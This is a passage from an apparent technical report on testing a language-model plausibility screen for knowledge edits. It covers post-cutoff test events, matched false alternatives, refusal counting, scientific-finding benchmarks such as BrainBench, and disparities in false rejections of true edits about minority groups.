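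For an open-weight model, events after its release are the safest choice, because the published weights can't contain them. The release date is less reliable for a hosted model, because the company may change the model later. Edits about the last months before the cutoff need a separate test set, since the training data includes some information about those months but perhaps only early, mistaken reports. One set of events can also serve several models if the tester lists beside each event the models to which it is new, as *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) does.

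A recent date doesn't guarantee that a claim is new to the model. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined claims from fact-checking articles published after the cutoffs of six models. Some were about historical events or established policies, so the models could judge them from older knowledge. Others were newly worded, but a model could settle them by combining several older facts. The tester should remove both sorts from the main set, and can look for them by running the set through a much older model. That model can't have been trained on reports of the events, so if it also prefers the true versions, the claims must be guessable from older facts or from their wording.

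### Pairing each event with a falsehood

How well the screen appears to work depends heavily on the false alternatives used to test it. The table gives three ways to make them, and each tests something different.

| True edit | False alternative | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A won the election. | Candidate B, who was equally likely to win, won it. | Whether the true answer has leaked |
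| The minister left office in March. | The minister was still in office in April. | Whether the model favours the old state of affairs |
| The minister left office in March. | The minister of a similar country left office in March. | Whether the screen separates real changes from rumours |

With two equally likely candidates, a model that has no information about the result should rate the true and false versions alike on average. The screen should then reject the same share of each, so its false rejection rate should equal one minus its false acceptance rate. If it rejects a clearly smaller share of the true reports than of the false ones, either the model had access to the result or the wording contains a clue. Such clues are likely if journalists wrote the true reports and a language model wrote the false ones. Writing both versions from one template removes most of them.

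Slocum and colleagues remarked that false versions of surprising events can look more plausible than the truth, so the screen may do worse than chance when the false alternative is that nothing changed. Suppose it refuses 60 of 100 true reports of a change and 10 of 100 false statements that nothing changed. A refusal then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.60/0.10, or 6. These pairs clearly show when the model's prior is out of date, but they give a poor estimate of the false acceptance rate in use. Few people would submit an edit saying that nothing has changed, because the model already gives that answer.

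An operator deciding whether to use the screen needs to compare how it handles true events and false rumours. Real incoming rumours are best, if the operator has logged enough of them and can establish which were false. Invented rumours should match the true events in kind, level of detail and time since the cutoff. Comparing real cabinet resignations with invented alien landings would show only that the screen rejects absurd claims.

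### Counting refusals apart from denials

When asked about an event missing from its training data, a model may answer "I don't know" or deny that the event happened. Pęzik and colleagues told models to write "I don't know" if they had no answer, and counted these refusals separately from wrong answers. After the last drop in accuracy they detected, refusal rates ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-OSS-120B refused 32% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 95%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and a different instruction would change the rates, but the differences are large enough that testers need to account for them.

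Denials can also be easy to miss. Pęzik and colleagues describe a model that was asked when George Foreman died and answered that he was still alive as of 2025. The boxer had died in March of that year. An automatic grader might score this answer highly because it is reasonable given the model's training data, but in a test of a screen it should count as a denial.

Refusals can also make the credence formula unreliable, because it leaves out evasive answers. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to "I don't know", 0.004 to assent and 0.006 to dissent. Its credence is 40%, which passes most thresholds, although assent and dissent together have only 1% of the probability. If a small change in wording moved assent to 0.0004 and dissent to 0.0096, the credence would fall to 4%. The tester should therefore record the probability of evasion for each claim, and report error rates separately for claims where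 that probability is high.

### An early measurement from headline checking

How an operator treats uncertain answers can matter more than the threshold. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT 3.5 check 40 political headlines, half of them true (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2024). It labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers for the other two. It labeled only 3 of the 20 true headlines true and 4 false, and gave uncertain answers for the other 13. The uncertain answers often included a statement that the model had no information on whether the event had happened.

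If the same judgments are used as a screen, the error rates depend heavily on how the operator treats uncertain headlines. If the operator rejects only the headlines that ChatGPT called false, the false rejection rate is 20% and the false acceptance rate is 10%. If the operator also rejects the uncertain ones, the false rejection rate rises to 85% and the false acceptance rate falls to zero. The stricter rule blocks two more falsehoods but rejects 13 more truths. With equal numbers of true and false edits, it is better only if accepting a falsehood is more than 6.5 times as harmful as rejecting a truth.

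ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, and 20 true headlines are too few for a precise estimate. The model called 4 of the 20 false, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 8% to 42% for the underlying rate. Estimating a rate near 20% to within five percentage points takes about 250 true events. DeVerna and colleagues found that removing the option of uncertainty, so that the model had to answer "true" or "false", did not improve its overall accuracy.

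They also tested how these judgments affected readers, in an experiment with 2,159 US participants. Some saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's fact checks, and others saw the headlines with checks written by people. Discernment was measured as the share of true headlines a person believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact checks raised it by about 18 percentage points, while ChatGPT's checks made no significant difference on average. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT had wrongly called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by about 9 points when it was unsure about them.

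Reviewers who see the screen's verdict before judging an edit may be swayed by it, and would then overturn fewer wrong refusals than the operator expects. The tester can check this by hiding the verdict from half the reviewers and comparing the two groups' decisions.

### Whether a warning about misinformation makes models reject the truth

An operator might try to improve a screen by telling the model how misinformation works before asking it to rate a claim, but this might make the model rate all claims as less credible. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tested such a briefing on claims about events after the model's training data ended. They had first catalogued persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear or authority, in 214,646 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed. The full briefing described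 these strategies and reminded the model that using one doesn't make a claim false.

The main experiment used GPT-4o-mini, which has an October 2023 training cutoff. The model rated 40 true claims and 240 AI-written false ones from 1 to 7 for believability, answering as each of 50 simulated US adults. The prompt contained the claim but no supporting evidence. Without a briefing, true claims averaged 4.03 and false ones 3.25. The gap shrank to 0.28 points for the 108 false claims on which the model reported no factual basis, so a threshold on unbriefed ratings would have separated these from the true claims poorly.

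The full briefing did not increase rejection of true claims on average. The mean rating of true claims rose to 4.69, while the mean rating of false claims fell to 2.63. The chance that the model rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one rose from about 68% to just over 81%. An ordinary accuracy prompt, which reminds the reader to consider whether a claim is true, did not widen the gap between GPT-4o-mini's ratings of true and false claims.

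The reminder was essential for a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Guo and colleagues described the persuasion strategies without it, the average believability rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, while that of false claims did not fall. The gap between the two ratings halved, from 0.88 to 0.44. With the reminder, the gap widened to 1.96, and the model rated true claims higher than it had without any briefing. A screen that used the incomplete briefing with a fixed threshold would probably have rejected more true edits without blocking more false ones.

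People responded less to the briefings. Among 749 US adults, average belief in true claims was almost identical under every briefing, at 5.08 or 5.09. The full briefing widened the gap in belief between true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. For claims participants found unfamiliar, the gap widened by 0.42 points.

These ratings come from a model imitating survey respondents, so they are not the credences that a screen would compute. Part of the gain may also come from the briefing helping the model recognise how GPT-4o writes falsehoods, because GPT-4o wrote the false claims, while Guo and colleagues compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources. They matched the two sets roughly for length but did not test false claims written by people. An operator considering a briefing should test it on pairs written from one template and check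 the results for true claims separately. In a further test on 2,000 false claims, every briefing, including the bare reminder, lowered believability. That test included no true claims, so it could not show whether the briefings also made the model reject those.

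## Testing the screen on new scientific findings

People can usually settle within days whether an election report is true, but a scientific finding may stay in doubt for years. This makes it hard to collect true edits for testing the screen. Testers can avoid this problem by asking only what a study reported, which they can check in the published abstract.

### BrainBench as a test of plausibility scoring

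*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of this kind called BrainBench. Neuroscientists took 200 *Journal of Neuroscience* abstracts from 2023 and wrote a second version of each with a different result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or changing "decreases" to "increases". They left the background and methods alone and kept the text coherent. The test-taker has to pick the original.

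The models don't answer in words. Instead, the researchers compute each version's perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds a text. A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a probability based on the ones before it. For an abstract with t tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose each token from ten equally likely ones. The version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice.

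The models, which included Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, averaged 81.4%. The 171 neuroscientists who took the test averaged 63.4%, or 66.2% if we count only the most expert fifth on each item. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts.

In 18.6% of pairs, the models ranked an altered result as more plausible than the real one. A plausibility screen would face a different task, so this error rate is not its false rejection rate.

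BrainBench always pairs a real abstract with an altered version, so every mistake both rejects a truth and accepts a falsehood. A screen instead compares a single claim's score with a threshold. Perplexity also varies with an abstract's topic and style. Pairing cancels this variation because the two versions share nearly all their text, but a fixed threshold does not. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation between abstracts is three times that of the gap between the two versions, and the threshold lies midway between the average scores for real and altered abstracts. A model that picks the original in 81.4% of pairs would then reject about 44% of the real abstracts and accept about 44% of the altered ones. An operator can avoid many of these errors by writing an altered version of each incoming finding and comparing the two scores.

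Most of the findings in BrainBench are also probably unsurprising to specialists. Luo and colleagues remark that a result a model predicts with high confidence "might be viewed as an incremental advance". Edits that correct a model's errors state things the model rates as improbable, so its error rate on them is probably higher than on BrainBench. But BrainBench treats the published result as correct, and some published results are wrong, so a few of the models' mistakes may be good judgements about the brain.

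In the experiment, models tuned for conversation did worse than the base models they came from. A chat model may have a better claim to hold beliefs, as Hofweber and colleagues argue, but its perplexities seem to be a poorer guide to scientific results for a screen. The models also did much worse when they were given only the sentences with the altered results, without the background and methods. Edit requests often consist of one such sentence, so a screen should score a finding together with a description of the study.

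### What the score tracks

A small model with narrow knowledge can score well on BrainBench. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 only on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. It picked the original 63% of the time, almost exactly as often as the human experts. The model had probably learned which results tend to go with which methods in that literature.

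In the same group's follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained GPT-2 models on the same papers with every text reversed character by character, and tested them on abstracts reversed the same way. These models did as well as those trained on normal text, and the largest ones beat the experts. They concluded that language models are general pattern learners, and that the models' success with language is weak evidence that they process it as people do.

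Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, later found mistakes in the comparison. The earlier experiment had left out the token that marks the start of a text and had used different token vocabularies for the two directions. They corrected these mistakes, retrained the models, and again found no significant difference in accuracy.

They also proved that a perfect model would show no difference. The probability of a text is the same whichever end one starts from, because for any two parts a and b,

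P(a) × P(b | a) = P(b) × P(a | b)

The reversed-text result shows that a model can score well without reading an abstract in the order a scientist would, from the methods to the results. It doesn't prove that the models lack scientific understanding, because a forward model and a backward model that had both learned the same distribution of texts perfectly would give every abstract the same perplexity.

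A low score from a plausibility screen shows that a finding fits poorly with the published record, but it is a poor measure of the quality of the new evidence. A careful study that overturns a consensus could get the same score as a careless one that contradicts it.

The reversed models also had higher perplexities on the real abstracts but were just as accurate. A threshold that suits one model could therefore reject far more true findings with an equally accurate model. The operator has to set it again whenever the model or its token vocabulary changes.

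A second language model is unlikely to catch the first one's mistakes. In the original study, the difficulty of BrainBench items had an average correlation of 0.75 between pairs of models, but only 0.15 between models and human experts. The corrected experiment gave similar figures, 0.74 and 0.11. Experts made more mistakes than the models, but on different items, which makes them a more useful check.

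### Newer models and a harder task

The models in the original BrainBench study date from 2023 or earlier. *Scientific capabilities and deployment sustainability of small-scale LLMs in biological wastewater treatment* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with 100 recent abstracts from wastewater research. Thirty experts picked the original abstract about 77% of the time. One small model, Gemma 4 E4B, scored about 81%, while Ministral 3 8B and a version of it trained further on wastewater research scored 88% to 92%.

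The best of these models still preferred the altered result in roughly one pair in twelve. We can't treat the improvement since 2023 as a measure of progress, because the wastewater experts also scored higher than the neuroscientists, which suggests that the altered wastewater results were easier to spot. Extra training on a field's papers seems to help a little, and in neuroscience it raised one model's accuracy by 3%.

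Picking between two results is much easier than predicting one. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to predict the outcomes of 405 physics, chemistry and biology experiments from their set-ups. The experiments were all published after March 2025. Some questions were multiple-choice, and others required a number or a written answer. The models got between 14% and 26% right, and human experts about 20%.

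The experts were much better than the models at knowing which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the experiments they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their predictability or confidence ratings. The models looked better calibrated on BrainBench, where they were more often right when the gap in perplexity was large. The tasks are too different to isolate the cause, but an operator who wants to refuse only the clearest cases should try the perplexity gap before the model's stated confidence.

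In SciPredict, background notes compiled by experts improved accuracy by about three percentage points on average, while notes that the models wrote for themselves often reduced it. A screen that asks a model to recall the relevant science before rating a finding could therefore make the ratings less accurate.

### Do models do worse on surprising findings?

An average over ordinary findings can hide a high error rate on surprising ones, so testers should report results by degree of surprise. One small study, *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026), classed 40 findings in economics and social policy as obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. Four models had to say whether a policy raised an outcome, lowered it or left it unchanged. They were right on 68.2% of the obvious cases and 69% of the counter-intuitive ones.

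This is weak reassurance, because the study deliberately used well-known findings that the models had probably seen in training. It therefore tested whether they could recall and apply surprising facts, while a screen has to assess surprising facts the model has not yet learned. The study's author also did the sorting, and three human raters agreed only modestly about which findings were intuitive.

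Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy by 26.7 points on the obvious cases but by only 13.8 on the counter-intuitive ones. Taking a majority vote over ten answers barely helped with counter-intuitive cases, because the models tended to repeat the same mistake. They were right only 39% of the time on one of the hardest cases, a famous finding that fining parents for collecting children late from daycare made them late more often.

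The best evidence on findings published after a model's training is about perplexity. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, scored the abstracts of more than two million papers with models trained before the papers appeared. The table gives averages for Llama 3 8B.

| Group of papers | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|
| Ordinary research articles | 9.15 |
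| *Physics World* breakthroughs of 2024 | 11.02 |
| Retracted research articles | 12.09 |
| *Chemical & Engineering News* "fascinating findings" of 2024 | 12.19 |
| Papers linked to *Nature*'s ten people of 2024 | 12.25 |
| Papers that a panel of scientists nominated as surprising | 13.20 |

The retracted papers are, on average, about as improbable as the celebrated ones, so a perplexity threshold low enough to exclude most of the retracted papers would probably exclude many of the celebrated ones too. The averages give no evidence that perplexity can be used to distinguish discoveries from errors, though the groups of celebrated papers are small and a retracted paper isn't always false.

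Perplexity also depends on wording. When Zhang and Evans replaced words with synonyms, scores moved by up to almost half a standard deviation. They consider this a marginal effect, which is fair for a study of two million papers. But it could determine whether a single edit near the threshold passes, so testers should try each finding in several wordings.

### Human reviewers as a comparison

Scientific institutions already screen new claims, and they reject some good ones. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned reviewers to proposals in a grant competition at a medical school. They measured each proposal's novelty by counting how many of its pairs of subject terms were new to the literature. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals.

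Journals make serious mistakes too. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals rejected the 14 that later gathered the most citations, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers. But the journals accepted only about 6% of submissions, so even a random choice would have had a fair chance of missing all 14. Papers that editors rejected without review also generally gathered fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers.

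In a study of 8,005 conference papers with public reviews, Zhang and Evans found that papers with high perplexity, a measure of surprise, received slightly better ratings on average. Reviewers also disagreed more about these papers and tended to be less confident. Among journal articles in the natural and social sciences, those with the highest perplexity were over-represented in both the most and the least prestigious journals.

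Experts also reject some surprising truths, so it would be unfair to expect a screen to admit them all. But most of the manuscripts in the medical study were eventually published in another journal. If a model's only screen refuses an edit, the edit can't be made unless the operator provides a second route.

### Ulcers and *Helicobacter pylori*

Before the 1980s, doctors mainly blamed stomach and duodenal ulcers on excess acid and often stress, and many thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to live in. Two Australians, the pathologist Robin Warren and the physician Barry Marshall, then discovered that bacteria cause most of these ulcers. To see how a screen would handle such a reversal, suppose a model had been trained on medical literature up to 1982. The table lists the claims that would have reached its screen.

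| Year | Claim | Likely view of a model trained to 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Curved bacteria live on the stomach lining of patients with gastritis. | Implausible, because acid should kill them |
| 1984 | Almost all of a group of ulcer patients carry the bacteria. | Implausible, unless the model has accepted the first claim |
| 1985 | Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis. | Implausible, and an odd thing for a doctor to do |
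| 1988 | Ulcers came back within a year in 21% of patients cleared of the bacteria and 84% of the others. | Implausible, because relapse should depend on acid |
| 1994 | An expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommends antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. | Implausible as medical advice |

In 1983 it would have been reasonable to doubt that bacteria caused ulcers, because the bacteria Warren and Marshall had seen in inflamed stomachs might have settled there as a result of the damage. Marshall's experiment on himself showed that they could cause gastritis, but he didn't develop an ulcer. The 1988 trial was much stronger evidence, because clearing the infection changed patients' outcomes. A good judge would have moved from doubt to acceptance over the decade.

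A screen that always uses the 1982 model can't do this, because its prior never changes. It might reject the causal claim in 1983 for good reasons, then reject it again in 1994 for the same reasons, even though they would no longer be good. A later section covers whether many separate reports can overcome such a prior. The order of the edits would also matter, since the later claims should be more probable under a model that has already been edited to include the bacteria's existence.

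These verdicts are guesses about an untested model, but they could be checked. The small GPT-2 model matched neuroscientists after training on a single field's papers, so one could train a similar model on gastroenterology papers up to 1982 and give it later abstracts, each paired with an altered version. The test should include every notable claim about ulcers from the period, including those that failed, because testing only a discovery that later won a Nobel Prize would count any scepticism as a mistake.

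### The case for distrusting surprising results

Surprising results are less likely to replicate. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 published psychology studies. A statistically significant effect was reported in 97% of the original studies but found in only 36% of the replications. Replication success had a correlation of about −0.24 with how surprising the original effect was.

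If the relationship is roughly linear, an effect one standard deviation more surprising than average would replicate about a quarter of the time, and an effect one standard deviation less surprising about half the time. That difference is useful, but it can't support a strict screen, because refusing the surprising effects would lose some real ones, and about half of the unsurprising effects that passed would still fail to replicate. A failed replication also doesn't prove the original effect false, and psychology may differ from other sciences.

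Language models may pick up some of the same signal. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) used models to simulate the participants in social science experiments. The simulations reproduced some of the effects that had replicated in people, but few of those that had failed to. A perplexity threshold doesn't involve simulating the experiment, so this result doesn't show that it would work equally well.

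Under the likelihood-ratio rule, one study should rarely settle a surprising question. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises a claim's probability from 10% to 64%, but from 1% to only about 14%.

### Single results and changed guidance

A startling result from one study should usually enter the model as a report of that study. For example, an operator could rewrite "Drug A halves the risk of stroke" as "A 2026 trial with 400 patients reported that drug A halved the risk of stroke". The second version can be true even if the drug turns out to be useless, and the operator can confirm it by checking the published paper. It also gives the model the result without presenting it as settled. A tester should run both versions of such claims through the screen. If the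 screen rejects the attributed versions as often as the bare claims, it is probably responding to the improbable effect without taking the attribution into account.

A screen should handle a revised clinical guideline differently from a new scientific finding. The revision is a case of belief update, like a change of minister, because the guideline itself has changed. Older documents in the training data are therefore weak evidence of what it now recommends. Once the operator has looked up the current guideline, the model's prior adds almost no information. The screen should check who issued the guidance, when, and what it replaces, rather than apply a plausibility threshold.

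Models tend to fall behind when medical knowledge changes. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 questions on which systematic reviews of the medical evidence had changed their conclusions over time. All eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge. They did not try to edit the models, so the results reflect the prior from which an edit would start. A screen built on that prior is likely to favour the old answer.

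Breast cancer screening advice makes a good test case because it has changed recently. In 2016 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended a mammogram every two years from the age of 50, and left earlier screening to individual choice. In 2024 it lowered the starting age to 40. Using a model trained mostly on data from before the change, a tester can run three claims about the current advice through the plausibility screen, with starting ages of 35, 40 and 50. If the screen accepts 50 and rejects 40, it is favoring the outdated guideline over the current one. If it rejects both 35 and 40, it isn't distinguishing the real revision from an invented one. Each claim must name the Task Force, because the American Cancer Society gives different advice.

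The operator has to check the source outside the model. In the study of policy findings, one prompt included an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect. On the counter-intuitive cases where the models had to choose a direction, accuracy fell from 70% with a plain question to 41.6% with this prompt. An unsupported "experts now agree" in an edit could sway a model in the same way, so the operator should confirm the consensus in the issuing body's own document before the claim reaches the model.

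## Testing the screen on facts about minority groups

A screen that does well on news and science may still reject far more true edits about one group of people than about everyone else. Sometimes the training data contain few texts about the group's people, places or language, so the model gives true details a low probability. We call this sparse coverage. Sometimes the data contain many texts about the group, but these are misleading, which we call stereotype.

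The Sorbs, a Slavic minority in eastern Germany, publish the daily newspaper *Serbske Nowiny* in Bautzen. A model trained on little text about the Sorbs may give this fact a low probability, and may give about the same probability to the false claim that the paper is published in Cottbus, another town with a Sorbian community. Stereotypes are more likely to affect the probability a model gives to the fact that most Roma in Europe live in settled homes. So much writing portrays the Roma as travellers that a model may give a higher probability to the false claim that most of them travel.

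To tell whether sparse coverage or a stereotype lowered the scores of true claims, a tester can pair each one with a false rival of the same form. The true claims should win about half the pairs if coverage is sparse, or somewhat more if the model has learned a little about the subject, but fewer than half if a stereotype is the cause. The cause also affects which repair will work. Comparing a claim with its rivals, which helped with the thirty election candidates, would also help with the Sorbian newspaper, because that claim scores low whichever town it names. It would not help with the claim about the Roma, because the strongest rival there is the stereotype.

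### The group gap

The group gap is the difference between two false rejection rates measured at the same threshold:

group gap = false rejection rate for the group − false rejection rate for everyone else

A screen's overall false rejection rate can look acceptable even when the rate for edits about a minority group is much higher. Suppose a screen receives 1,000 true edits, 100 of them about a minority group, and rejects 23 of those 100 and 27 of the other 900. The overall false rejection rate is 5%, but the rate is 23% for edits about the minority group and 3% for the rest. Almost half of the wrongly rejected edits are about the minority group, although only a tenth of all the edits are.

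A random sample of edits is a poor way to find such a gap. Among 300 true edits, only about 30 would concern the minority group, and 7 refusals out of 30 are consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from 12% to 41%. As in the test on news, a precise estimate takes more than 250 relevant true edits, so the tester should collect edits about the group separately. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) make a similar complaint in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that existing evaluations obscure failures on rare knowledge.

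The two sets of edits should also contain similar kinds of claim. If the minority edits are mostly names and dates while the others are mostly yes-or-no claims, a fixed threshold will produce a gap in rejection rates even if the model is equally accurate on both subjects.

No published study appears to have measured how often a plausibility screen rejects true edits about different groups. The evidence below comes from quizzes, fact-checking and bias tests, so applying it to rejected edits is an inference.

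### Evidence on sparse coverage

Models answer questions more accurately when their training data mention the answer often. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

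To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers trained a smaller model with and without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents greatly reduced accuracy on questions that originally had many of them. People who could read the background text were most accurate on the questions about rare facts, so those questions were not simply harder.

A second model may have the same gaps. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training datasets and found that the same facts tended to be common or rare in each, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.97.

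Medicine shows a similar pattern. Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, found that the accuracy of BioMedLM, a model trained on medical papers, was about 23% lower, in relative terms, for pairs of terms that appear together in fewer than 10 papers than for pairs that appear together in at least 1,000. When they edited the facts in with ROME, a mechanistic editing method, the model reproduced at least 98% of them, whether rare or common. When they rephrased the questions, it answered 68% correctly for the rarest facts and 73% for the most common. So a screen that refuses edits about rare subjects blocks corrections that work almost as well as those about common subjects.

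Yi and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to questions with several correct answers, which are common among rare facts. High blood pressure, for instance, can lead to heart disease, stroke or kidney disease. A screen that compares a claim with alternative answers should leave out the other correct ones, because they would count against the claim.

Comparing world regions is closer to testing facts about minority groups. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) asked three models from 2024 to label 600 statements true, false or unclear. Without outside sources, the models' accuracy ranged from 43% to 67% on statements from Africa and from 75% to 97% on those from North America.

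These accuracy figures combine true and false statements and count "unclear" as wrong, so they don't show how the rate of false rejections differs between regions. The published counts for true and false statements aren't broken down by region.

| Model | True statements called false (of 300) | True statements called unclear (of 300) | False statements called true (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 75 | 21 |
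| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 3 | 89 |

If an operator used GPT-4o as a screen and refused only the statements it labeled false, the false rejection rate would be under 2%. Also refusing those it labeled unclear would raise the rate to 27%. Llama's errors were mostly false statements that it labeled true, so its lower accuracy on African statements may mean that it would admit more falsehoods about Africa, and may be weak evidence of how many truths it would refuse.

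The true statements were also relatively easy, because they came from leading newspapers in each region. *Global-Liar* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier version of the same collection and found that five versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 labelled at most 3 of 150 older true statements false, but one version of GPT-4 labelled 42 of them unclear. Mirza and colleagues suspect that many of these facts were already in the training data. A test of how a screen handles sparsely covered facts therefore needs true claims from local papers and community records as well as the national press.

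The language of an edit can matter too. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. It measured how often a model scored a random true claim above a random false one; guessing would give 50%. On average, the models did so 87% of the time in English and 82% in the other languages. For the smallest model, Llama-3B, the figure was 86% in English but only 52% in Arabic.

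Llama-3B had at least partly learned these facts in Arabic. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, separated true from false Arabic claims with a score of 87%. Such a probe may be unreliable for screening edits, since a later section describes one that responded to how normal a statement was instead of whether it was true. The Arabic claims were translations of the same facts, so the experiment doesn't measure how well models know the local affairs of Arabic speakers.

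Translating an edit into English before scoring it may help. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave models claims with misleading or incomplete evidence and found that accuracy fell further in languages with less training data. Machine-translating Greek and Romanian claims into English recovered much, but not all, of the difference.

### Evidence on stereotype

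Stereotypes seem to affect models most when the text gives little other information. *BiasTrace* (2026) tested models on BBQ, a benchmark that asks which of two people fits a stereotyped description. When the text stated the answer, the models got between 7% and 29% of the questions wrong, but at most 4.4% of those errors followed the stereotype. Most of the other errors were answers of "unknown". Edits are often a single sentence, so they more closely resemble the BBQ questions whose text doesn't state the answer.

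In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) put such questions to six decision models, which return a probability for each option so that software can act on the top one. The correct answer was always "unknown". Havinga then discarded every answer below a confidence threshold that one maker gives as an example. This removed many stereotyped answers, but in three models it removed a larger share of the answers that went against the stereotype. In IBM's model, the stereotyped share of the answers that named a person rose from 76% to 85%. In Perplexity's it rose from 81% to 100%, although only 16 of 43 answers remained. In Liquid AI's it fell from 72% to 67%.

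A cutoff can also turn a modest preference into a large difference in decisions. Perplexity's model gave the stereotyped person an average probability of 65% but named that person in 81% of the answers that named someone. A plausibility screen could similarly reject true edits near its threshold because of a small penalty for contradicting a stereotype.

Grammatical errors in an edit may worsen the screen's bias against facts that contradict stereotypes. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) added mistakes typical of second-language learners to WinoBias, which tests whether models can tell which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.8 points when the correct answer matched a stereotype and by 8.7 to 11.3 points when it contradicted one. Correcting an edit's grammar before scoring it is an easy precaution.

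Some evidence suggests that models resist stereotypes. The twelve models tested in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) tended to agree that most engineers are male but to reject the sentence "Engineers are male" as inaccurate. This finding doesn't show how they would rate a true claim about a particular female engineer. It also means a screen might refuse true generalisations about a group because they resemble stereotypes.

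The direction of a bias is also hard to predict. Havinga asked the same six models to decide on loans, visas and similar requests, changing only the person's gender, and five slightly favoured women. The tester can test a screen the same way by scoring pairs such as "The surgeon who led the operation was a woman" and the same sentence with "man", and counting how often the verdict changes.

The group test needs repeating after each large batch of edits. *"Flex Tape Can't Fix That"* (2024) found that editing a model's information about one person could lower its confidence in correct facts about other people, with Black, East Asian and Jewish people among the most affected. A later section covers whether bias persists over many edits.

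### Fricker's credibility deficit

The philosopher Miranda Fricker argued in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) that we can wrong people in their capacity as knowers. One such wrong is what she calls testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. Her main example is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which disbelieves Tom Robinson because he is black. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* describes the result as a credibility deficit.

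A screen that scores only the claim gives the same verdict whoever submits the edit, so it doesn't fit this account. *Content-Focused Epistemic Injustice* (Dembroff and Whitcomb, 2019) describes a closer case, in which a hearer rejects a claim out of prejudice about its content. In *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, Dorian says that the actress Sibyl Vane is a genius, and Lord Henry answers that "no woman is a genius". Lord Henry rejects the claim because of what he believes about women, not because of any prejudice against Dorian as a speaker.

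When a screen gives a fact a low score because of a stereotype, the case resembles Lord Henry's reply, since the score reflects prejudice in the training text. Sparse coverage is harder to classify, because Dembroff and Whitcomb's condition requires prejudice, and a low score for the Sorbian newspaper may reflect only a shortage of text. But the harm they describe is that people systematically and unfairly distort knowledge about oppressed groups, reject it or make it unavailable. A screen could contribute to that harm even if its operator isn't prejudiced.

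Fricker's own concept applies once an operator starts to judge contributors by how many of their edits the screen refuses. At the rates in the example above, someone who submits 100 true edits about the minority group will have about 23 refused, compared with about 3 for someone who submits 100 true edits about other subjects. If the operator then trusts the first contributor less, that person suffers a credibility deficit despite being just as accurate. Members of a group probably submit many of the edits about it, so the deficit would often fall on them. *A Tale of Two Injustices* (2021) argues that prejudice against speakers and prejudice against content compound each other in academic philosophy.

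### Group-specific thresholds

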